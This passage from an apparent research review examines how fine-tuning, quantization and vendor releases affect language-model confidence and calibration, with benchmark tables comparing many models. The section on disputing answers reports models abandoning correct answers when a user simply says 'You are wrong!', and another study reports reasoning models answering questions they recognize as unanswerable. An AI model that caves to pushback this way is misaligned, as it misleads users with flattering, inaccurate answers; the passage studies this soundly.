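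Neither experiment used a model that had stopped admitting ignorance because of fine-tuning, but models can make poor use of the information they have. Wagner gave Llama 3.1 8B 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false premises. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. When Wagner used a probe to choose which questions came with that instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. It missed more false premises, but its challenges were more likely to be justified. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar problem in reasoning models, which often show signs of recognizing an unanswerable question while reasoning and then answer it anyway.

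### Where the network adjusts its confidence

If training changes how a model expresses confidence but leaves the underlying information in place, the change should be visible somewhere in the network. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two types of neurons in the final layer that adjust confidence. The first type, entropy neurons, was found in models from several families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 7B.

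Entropy neurons change a model's confidence indirectly, through the step that rescales its activations to a standard size before it computes the logits. An entropy neuron adds a large value in a direction that has almost no effect on the logits. This increases the overall size of the activations, so the rescaling shrinks everything else. If the activations have a size of 10 and the neuron adds 10 at a right angle to them, the new size is $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx14.1$, and the rest shrinks by a factor of 1.41. Logits of 2 and 0 become 1.41 and 0, and the model's confidence in the first option falls from 88% to 80%. The effect is like raising the temperature, since the model becomes less confident but usually predicts the same token.

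Token frequency neurons, the second type, move a model's predictions toward or away from each token's overall frequency. These frequencies are a sensible fallback when the model is very uncertain about the next token.

Models also seem to adjust their confidence over several layers. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, applied the output step of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to the activations at each layer, as if the network ended there. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise at about layer 22 and leveled off by layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. They found similar trends in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B.

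They averaged the changes that Phi-2's last three layers made to its activations. Adding a little more of this average lowered ECE without reducing accuracy, on the questions they used to compute it and on others. But this didn't carry over to Mistral or Llama 2. The layer-by-layer ECEs should also be interpreted with some caution, because the model doesn't normally produce output from layer 28. A high ECE there may partly reflect activations that aren't yet in the form the output step expects.

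These mechanisms haven't yet explained why assistants are more confident than base models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that base and post-trained models have largely the same entropy neurons, with similar output weights, and concluded that these neurons can't account for the difference in confidence. That conclusion may be too strong, since a neuron's effect also depends on how strongly earlier layers activate it, which post-training could change.

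Other parts of the comparison fit the idea that training preserves information while changing behavior. A probe trained to recognize true statements in the base Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate on the Instruct model as a probe trained on that model, within four points on six test sets. But the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed substantially. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. This result concerns refusals for safety reasons, and admissions of ignorance might behave differently.

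### Borrowing the base model's confidence

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover better-calibrated confidence without knowing which parts of the network changed. It uses a base model to score the answers of the assistant built from it. The method also handles free text, whereas the earlier one by Luo and colleagues works only on multiple-choice questions.

In the first variant, ReEval, the assistant answers the question as usual. The base model then reads the same question and answer, and the confidence is the average probability it gives to the answer's $T$ tokens:

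$$c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This requires running a second model of the same size. The second variant, Proj, avoids most of that computation. Training runs both models on the same questions and answers and fits a linear formula that converts the assistant's final-layer activations into the base model's. Afterward, the system needs only this formula and the base model's output layer to estimate confidence. The assistant's answers don't change, and neither variant needs answers labeled as right or wrong.

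These are the ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with temperature scaling, which does need labeled answers, for comparison:

| Dataset | Assistant's own probabilities | ReEval | Proj | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
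| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Across three assistants and these five datasets, ReEval had an average ECE of 0.164 and Proj 0.186. The best other method that needs no labels, asking the assistant to state its confidence, averaged 0.287, so the two variants cut ECE by 43% and 35%. Temperature scaling usually had an even lower ECE, but it depended on labels from the dataset it was used on. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on one dataset and used it on another, its ECE for Llama rose by an average of 0.089, while Proj's barely changed.

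Errors of 0.25 or 0.30 are still large, and the averaging is one likely reason. If the base model gives "Barack" a 40% probability and then gives "Obama" 100%, the average is 70%, but the probability of the whole name is only 40%. The method can also miss a mistake when the base model and the assistant have learned the same error, because the base model will then give the wrong answer a high score. Trained confidence has a similar problem, since it can follow a model's consistency instead of its accuracy.

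ReEval's success is weak evidence of what survives fine-tuning inside an assistant, because the confidence comes from a different model. Proj is better evidence, since it starts from the assistant's own activations and uses no labels for which answers are right. On MMLU, Llama's Brier score was 0.150 with Proj and 0.202 with temperature scaling, even though their ECEs were almost the same. A lower Brier score at a similar ECE implies that Proj was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and did not just make the assistant less confident about everything. On TriviaQA, however, temperature scaling had the better Brier score.

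Proj also kept ECE on TriviaQA below 0.06 at each stage of Olmo 2 7B's post-training, while the assistant's own ECE rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues did not test reasoning models or models that customers had fine-tuned further. Proj might need retraining after such fine-tuning, because its formula depends on the assistant's activations.

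A company that runs an open model can try any of these methods, though some also require the weights of the original or base model. A customer using a closed model through an interface can't train a probe on its activations or run its base version. Anyone who sees only the answers depends on the company running the model to read the signal inside it and pass on any warning.

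## Compression experiments: quantization

Companies often compress an open model before running it. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and quantizing them to 8 or 4 bits cuts their memory to about a half or a quarter. Most methods involve no further training, and accuracy typically drops by only a few points. But quantization slightly changes almost every weight, and these changes, like those from fine-tuning, shift the scores that determine the model's confidence.

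### From rounded weights to shifted probabilities

In the simplest method, round-to-nearest, each weight moves to the closest value that the smaller format can store. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, applied it to two small Qwen3 models like this:

1. Split each layer's weights into groups of 64 and find the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. Suppose it is 0.70.
2. Divide it by the number of steps available on each side of zero, which is 7 with 4 bits and 127 with 8 bits. One step is then 0.10 at 4 bits and about 0.0055 at 8 bits.
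3. Round every weight to a whole number of steps. A weight of 0.23 becomes 0.20 at 4 bits and 0.2315 at 8 bits. A weight of 0.04 becomes zero at 4 bits, as about 16% of the smaller model's weights did.
4. Run the model with the rounded weights. Each neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs, so the errors partly cancel. What remains passes through the later layers and shifts the logits.

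With two possible answers, A and B, the model's confidence in A depends only on the gap $g$ between their logits:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Suppose A starts ahead and rounding reduces the gap by 0.8:

| Gap before | Confidence in A before | Gap after | Confidence in A after | Top answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 4.2 | 98.5% | A |
| 2.0 | 88% | 1.2 | 77% | A |
| 0.3 | 57% | −0.5 | 38% | B |

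The confidence changes in every row, but the answer changes only in the last one, where the shift is larger than the gap. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) derives the same rule for any number of options: the top token changes only if another token gains on it by more than the original gap between them.

The table also shows that the same rounding error changes confidence most on questions where the model is already unsure. When the confidence is $p$, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap changes it by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is $0.25\,\delta$ at 50% confidence but only $0.01\,\delta$ at 99%.

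Quantization can also change a model's answers while leaving its accuracy almost the same. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions when the model judged other models' responses. Its accuracy moved by only 0.07 percentage points, because 96 decisions switched between correct and incorrect in one direction and 94 in the other.

### Does quantization harm calibration?

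In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) compressed models to 4 bits with GPTQ, which rounds one layer at a time and uses sample texts to keep each layer's output close to the original. The models' confidence in the true answers fell and their calibration error rose, though the effects differed between model families and sizes. The effect was largest on questions where the original model had low confidence, as expected from the arithmetic above.

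Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found mostly small changes. They tested five models at 8 and 4 bits on five tasks with one-word answers, such as answering yes-or-no questions and classifying film reviews. At 4 bits, average confidence usually fell slightly. The largest drop was 13%, for Llama 2 7B on recognizing toxic comments, where accuracy also fell, by 14%. The model's confidence could therefore still have matched its accuracy about as well as before.

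They measured calibration with a version of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and they published the results as a chart without exact values. The direction of the change depended on the family:

| Model | Calibration after quantization |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Mixed at 4 bits, consistently better at 8 bits |
| Phi-2 | Similar or better at 4 bits, erratic at 8 bits |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | Similar or worse |
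| Mistral 7B | Usually better |

Some of these differences may be noise. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight assistants with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters before and after quantization, on five datasets and at two precisions. Of the 80 changes in ECE, 11 were larger than sampling error would easily explain, though chance alone would produce about 4. Six of the 11 were improvements. For 68 of the 80, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 0.03, whereas the 4-bit changes in the 2024 GPTQ study reached about 0.04.

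In a larger comparison, quantization worsened calibration in a modest majority of cases. Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested eight models on nine datasets at 4 bits. GPTQ with ordinary Wikipedia text raised ECE in 58% of the 72 cases, and NF4, another common 4-bit format, raised it in 67%. Accuracy fell more often, in 76% of cases with GPTQ and 85% with NF4.

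Quantization tends to lower confidence, so it can improve calibration in an overconfident model and worsen it in an underconfident one. In *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive an upper bound on calibration error that treats right and wrong predictions separately. They use it to argue that quantization can in theory reduce the error, although lowering the bound doesn't guarantee that the error itself will fall.

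### Why the studies disagree

Accuracy after quantization depends heavily on the number of bits, and small models are more sensitive to rounding. In Khan and colleagues' tests on four sets of multiple-choice questions, 6-bit round-to-nearest quantization did not reduce the accuracy of either Qwen3 model. At 4 bits, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points and the 0.6-billion-parameter model lost 14.3. At 3 bits, both were close to guessing. Round-to-nearest is the crudest method, and better ones lose less accuracy at 3 and 4 bits, so results from one 4-bit method may not apply to another.

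*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) covers Llama models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and six quantization methods, and finds that reliability peaked in mid-sized models at 4 bits. Reliability here includes robustness to rewording as well as calibration and uncertainty, so the best model for calibration alone might be different.

The method used to score a model's answers can reverse the measured effect of quantization. On a test where models choose between a correct answer and a made-up one, Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantization raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy by 9.8 points when they scored the text of each answer by its average log-probability. When they labeled the answers A and B and compared the probabilities of the letters, accuracy fell by 13.6 points. Across all their models and four sets of questions, the changes measured by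 the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10, although a correlation of about 0.77 was possible even with random noise. Since ECE depends on accuracy, the scoring method can also determine whether quantization appears to help or harm calibration.

One reason is that quantization changes models' preferences for particular answers or positions. Abbas and colleagues found the largest increase in ECE, 0.154, in the smallest model on yes-or-no questions. Its share of "Yes" answers fell from 58% to 19%, although "Yes" was correct for 62% of the questions. The model was barely better than chance on these questions both before and after quantization. When the researchers corrected the shift towards "No" with a single adjustment to the model's scores, the increase in ECE became a decrease of 0.031.

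Khan and colleagues saw a similar drift towards certain letters. At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen3 model's choices were as skewed as if it had picked one letter 78% of the time, compared with 40% at 16 bits. Averaging its probabilities over four orderings of the options, so that each answer appeared once in every position, cut its ECE from 0.33 to 0.09 and raised its accuracy from 35% to 48%. This improvement suggests that much of the apparent miscalibration came from the positions of the answers. The averaging takes four times as much computation per question.

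### Discrimination after quantization

Quantization may make a model's confidence less useful for finding its mistakes, even if ECE hardly changes. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) asked Qwen2-VL, a chatbot that accepts images, to name the food in 100 photographs. Each photograph appeared in 19 versions, most with blur, glare or another defect.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC of token probabilities | Answers with a stated confidence |
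|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16 bits | 90.4% | 0.95 | 99% |
| 2B, 4 bits | 88.8% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 7B, 4 bits | 93.5% | 0.98 | 100% |

At 4 bits, the 2-billion-parameter model lost only 1.6 points of accuracy, but its token probabilities became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It also failed to state a confidence when asked for a third of its answers. ECE was between 0.01 and 0.07 for every version and both confidence measures, so it would not have revealed the problem.

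Ferdous recommends using a fixed memory budget for a larger model at 4 bits instead of a smaller one at 16. The results support this for this model family and task, but Ferdous didn't test the larger model at 16 bits, so the results don't show whether quantization harmed it too. The 1,900 answers per version also come from only 100 photographs.

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, asked whether quantization changes the subjects on which a model judges itself well. The experiment gave Llama 3 8B Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a popular format with roughly 5 bits per weight. Confidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Alongside AUROC, Cacioli used a measure from psychology called the M-ratio:

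$$\text{M-ratio}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the model answers the questions. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that would produce the observed link between the model's confidence and correctness if it judged its own answers ideally. An M-ratio of 1 means that the model's confidence is as informative as expected from its performance.

| Subject | M-ratio, 16 bits | M-ratio, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits |
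|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 1.54 | 0.61 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| Science and technology | 1.44 | 1.35 | 0.643 | 0.619 |
| Geography | 0.80 | 1.21 | 0.668 | 0.629 |
| History | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.672 | 0.669 |

Arts and literature went from the best subject to the worst when ranked by M-ratio. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two formats. The published values give −0.20, but the difference means little with only four subjects. The ranking by AUROC was identical in both formats, a correlation of 1.00.

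The AUROC result is more believable than the M-ratio result. Cacioli warns that M-ratio is unstable when $d'$ is small, and $d'$ was below 0.9 for every subject and below 0.5 for several. But four subjects would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and at 16 bits the top three AUROCs were within 0.012 of each other. Results from one model also can't show whether the ranking of subjects usually survives quantization.

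The choice of measure affected a training experiment. Cacioli used M-ratios at 5 bits to identify science as Llama's weak subject, trained the model to improve its confidence there, and tested the result at 16 bits. The training did not help, and the untrained model's M-ratio for science was already 1.44 at 16 bits.

### Models that match images to text

The largest experiment on quantization and calibration tested models that match images to captions, rather than models that write text. CLIP and its relatives score how well each of several captions matches an image, then turn the scores into probabilities. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) applied 16 quantization techniques to ten such models. In nearly 40% of about 20,000 test runs at 8 bits, the quantized model had a lower ECE than the original.

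The effect varied with the pretraining data. Calibration often improved in models trained on curated collections of images and captions, while ECE rose by 49% in models trained on LAION, a noisier collection from the web. Bouguerra and colleagues suggest that rounding reduces overconfidence in the models trained on curated data. But they also report that models trained on WIT, one of the curated collections, were underconfident before rounding, so this explanation can't apply to them. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

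Among methods without retraining, quantizing the text encoder increased expected calibration error (ECE) the most, by 98%. These models multiply each image-text similarity score by a fixed number, the logit scale, before computing probabilities. When both the image and text encoders are quantized, rounding errors from each change the scores, and the original scale no longer suits them.

Retuning that one number is a form of temperature scaling. It lowered the average ECE of fully quantized models to 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the originals. The originals didn't get the same retuning, so the result shows that the damage is easy to repair, but not that quantized models are inherently better calibrated. A chatbot has no separate text part, so the 98% figure shouldn't be applied to one.

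### Preserving confidence during quantization

GPTQ's sample texts offer another way to protect a model's confidence. (Quantization researchers call these texts "calibration data," although they have nothing to do with calibration in the sense used here.) Yang and colleagues choose some of them from questions on which the original model hesitates. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its probabilities for the two likeliest options, the doubt score is

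$$1-(p_1-p_2)$$

A question with probabilities of 51% and 49% scores 0.98, and one with 95% and 5% scores 0.10. The method mixes the highest-scoring questions with generic text and then runs GPTQ as usual, so the compressed model takes no extra compute to run.

The best mixture depended on the task. For deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question, a mixture with 75% doubtful questions stayed closest to the original model's decisions. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, a 50% mixture or a simpler selection rule worked better. Yang and colleagues give a reason why no mixture should suit every task. If a share $\theta$ of the questions in actual use and a share $r$ of the sample texts are borderline, the average loss of fidelity on the two sets can differ by up to $|\theta-r|$.

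Yang and colleagues aimed to preserve the original model's behavior, including any miscalibration. Their method didn't make ECE more likely to improve. ECE rose in 58% of cases with either the 50% mixture or plain Wikipedia text, and in 63% with the 75% mixture.

### Refitting the threshold at the deployed precision

A more dependable remedy is to fit a new threshold to the changed scores. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) did this for three models on ARC-Challenge in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Their threshold is related to the conformal threshold described earlier, but it determines which questions the model should answer and is meant to keep the error rate on those questions (the risk) below 10%. For each possible threshold, they count the mistakes among the held-out questions that the model would answer, then compute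 an upper limit that the true error rate should exceed only 5% of the time. They choose the most permissive threshold whose limit is no higher than 10%.

They repeated the fitting at each precision, using the model's scores at that precision:

| Model | Precision | Accuracy on all questions | Questions answered | Error rate on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 bits | 87.4% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
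| | 8 bits | 86.3% | 81.3% | 7.0% |
| | 4 bits | 84.6% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 bits | 82.4% | 69.5% | 6.7% |
| | 8 bits | 81.8% | 70.2% | 6.8% |
| | 4 bits | 79.3% | 61.8% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 bits | 77.7% | 29.4% | 5.4% |
| | 8 bits | 76.0% | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| | 4 bits | 74.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |

The average error rate stayed below 10% in every case because the models answered fewer questions. Between 16 and 4 bits, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than four points, but the share of questions it answered fell from 29% to about 6%.

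The averages also hide some failures. The error rate exceeded 10% in 8% to 15% of 500 random splits of the data, more than the intended 5%. That share was already 9% to 11% at 16 bits, so quantization isn't the main cause. Salem and colleagues attribute the excess to having only about 586 held-out questions. They didn't report results with the old 16-bit threshold, so the experiment shows that refitting works reasonably well, but not how much harm it prevented.

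At 8 bits, matching the precision may not be enough when collecting scores for a new threshold. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), a widely used 8-bit method, a model's answer to a question can depend on which other questions are in the same batch. Rearranging the batches changed 0.8% to 6.4% of the models' choices, often about as many as quantization itself had changed. LLM.int8() rounds the model's activations as well as its weights, and rounding the activations can turn tiny numerical differences between batches into different answers. The 4-bit NF4 format leaves activations at 16 bits and hardly had the problem. An operator using LLM.int8() should therefore collect the scores with the same software and batch settings that will serve real users.

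## Tests of deployed systems: how the model families differ

Outside researchers can test most commercial models only through the answers the models give. They can count how often a model declines to answer, ask it to state its confidence as a percentage, dispute its answer, or repeat the same question many times. The results differ widely between companies and between successive models from the same company.

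### Guessing and declining

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of specialist facts called *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent wrote its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software and have short, exact answers. Models get no search tools. In the prompt, they are told that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A grading model marks replies as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "25" counts as partly right and "28.0" as wrong.

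The measure that gets the most attention is the "hallucination rate":

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate leaves out right answers. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right and give no partly right answers. If the first has a rate of 50%, it gave 20 wrong answers and declined 20 questions, so it was right 75% of the time when it answered. If the second has a rate of 10%, it gave 4 wrong answers and declined 36 questions, so it was right 94% of the time when it answered.

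In a November article, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort, the setting that lets a model reason longest before answering. In October, the company reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard, lists far lower rates for Google's models at high effort, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

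The leaderboard also gives a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If $a$ is the percentage right and $h$ the hallucination rate, the net score is $a-h(100-a)$. One can use this to work out roughly what each model did with 100 questions:

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 59 | 5 | 37 |
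| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68 | 22 | 10 |

(The rows don't all add up to 100 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones than Carbon. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer Fable, but others would probably prefer Carbon. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra.

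The hallucination rate measures how willing a model is to guess, which is different from calibration. Imagine a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of 50 answers, 60% sure of 20 and 10% sure of 30. Its rate depends entirely on how sure it has to be before it answers:

| Answers when it is | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% sure | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
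| At least 50% sure | 57 | 13 | 30 | 30% |
| Sure to any degree | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

The model's knowledge and its ability to estimate whether its answers are right are the same in every row. The net score is highest in the middle row because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. But the prompt doesn't mention that penalty, so a model that answers only when it is at least 75% confident isn't making a mistake.

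A model can also get a low rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that must have declined almost everything it didn't know. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested.

### How families change between releases

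A year earlier, the order was almost the reverse. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates more than three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, released that month, had a rate of 88%, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*.

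| Family | Late 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 88% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 11% (Gemini 4 Carbon), 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |
| GPT | 81% (GPT-5) | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Grok | 64% (Grok 4) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| Claude | 26% (Haiku 4.5), 48% (Opus 4.1) | 50% (Opus 5.5), 73% (Fable 5.1) |

The figure for Grok 4.20 comes from a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published when GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model. In October 2026, the company replaced the original test with a 3,000-question version that left out questions that had become too easy. The change probably had little effect on the comparison. Fable 5.1's rate was 72.6% on the old test, and its published scores imply about 69% on the new one, which is a small difference compared with Gemini's fall from 88% to 11%.

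Open models varied too. In November 2025, Llama 3.1 405B had one of the lowest rates, at 51%. This gave it a better net score than the newer and larger Kimi K2 models, although Llama was less capable on most other tests. A model's general ability and its developer's reputation for caution are therefore poor predictors of how often it will guess.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more right answers and more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same pattern in the closely related Fable models. Accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so the net score didn't change. Fable 5.1 seems to have answered more of the questions it had about an even chance of getting right.

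### Asking for a percentage

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, measured calibration directly by asking 15 commercial model configurations to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and give a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was right. The first author wrote the questions and kept them private so that they couldn't end up in training data. A quarter of them tested spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter exact wording, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

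A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The last column below gives, for comparison, the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its own average accuracy $a$ for every question, which is $a(1-a)$.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
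|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

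Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more questions right, while Opus's percentages were more informative about which answers were right. The percentages from GPT-5 Nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, improved on a constant confidence by almost as much as Opus's did. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro were no better than a constant, and Flash-Lite would have done much better by giving the same number every time. Part of any improvement over a constant probably came from recognizing the type of question, since a model can score well by giving high confidence on arithmetic questions and 25% on the unknowable ones.

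Within Google's 3.1 generation, ECE ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, a wider spread than the gap between the best models of the three companies. Calibration also changed quickly within one product line. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, but ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.069.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated. In each Claude generation they tested, the Opus model did have a lower Brier score than the Sonnet model. But GPT-5 Mini and Nano both scored better than the full GPT-5 at low effort (0.141). They may also have benefited from the scoring of refusals. The researchers treated a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, and Nano refused 18.7% of the time. Most refusals on the wording questions were about copyright, so they reveal little about what the model knew.

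Comparing levels of reasoning effort is cleaner because the underlying GPT-5 model stays the same. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then hardly changed at high effort (0.121). Accuracy and ECE barely differed between low and standard effort, so the extra reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. All of these differences come from just 200 questions, and repeating each one three times doesn't enlarge that sample.

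### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with most of the analysis plan registered in advance. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

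Since those tests differ in more than difficulty, the researchers built one called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. They told a model a person's sex and minimum age, then asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$, it is

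$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person reaches age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. When the guess had to be within one year, the models gave themselves a 34.2% chance on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they said 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Their confidence moved in the right direction, but not far enough.

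The models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others, although their guesses were only slightly better. Chat models stated their confidence as a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, and reasoning models in 61%. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which the company trained from the same base model. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where 1 means roughly that confidence stays the same as questions get harder and 0 means that it falls as much as accuracy does. V3 scored 0.782 and R1 0.053. The researchers told both models to reason step by step, so R1's advantage probably came from its training or from reasoning at greater length.

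LifeEval may be a poor test of whether a model can recognize the limits of its knowledge, however. A model that has memorized the life tables can calculate the uncertainty about when a person will die, yet it could still be unable to identify which of its own beliefs about chemistry are false. On the other tests, the researchers dropped a question if any model gave an unusable reply, which cut the logic test from 230 questions to 86. They also dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure," so the results exclude some of the models' expressions of doubt.

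### Disputing the answer

Users often question an answer instead of asking for a confidence percentage. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 math and reasoning problems, then replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
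| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers when told it was wrong, but only 9 when asked whether it was sure. GPT-5.2 was more easily swayed by being asked whether it was sure than by being told it was wrong. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that the models have learned different conversational habits, such as treating a user's doubt as evidence of a mistake. But they scored each follow-up reply as either right or wrong, so a reply that expressed doubt without repeating the answer may have counted as wrong. They also didn't test how often the models change their answers when simply asked again, without any pressure.

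Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100, adding that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracting it if the answer was wrong. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was the best calibrated. The score can't support that conclusion because it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model does best by reporting 100 whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Gemini got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by always reporting 100. It scored 13,795, so it may have reported near-certainty about everything, including its mistakes. The other three models all scored higher than they would have by always reporting 100, so their confidence contained some information about which answers were right.

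### Asking the same question many times

Consistent answers can still be wrong, although Gemini's refusal to back down and its high score both looked like good judgment. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among a model's repeated answers is a good sign that they are right. Students in a graduate computer science course collected 50 answers per question from three sizes of GPT-4.1, using graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and competition math (AIME).

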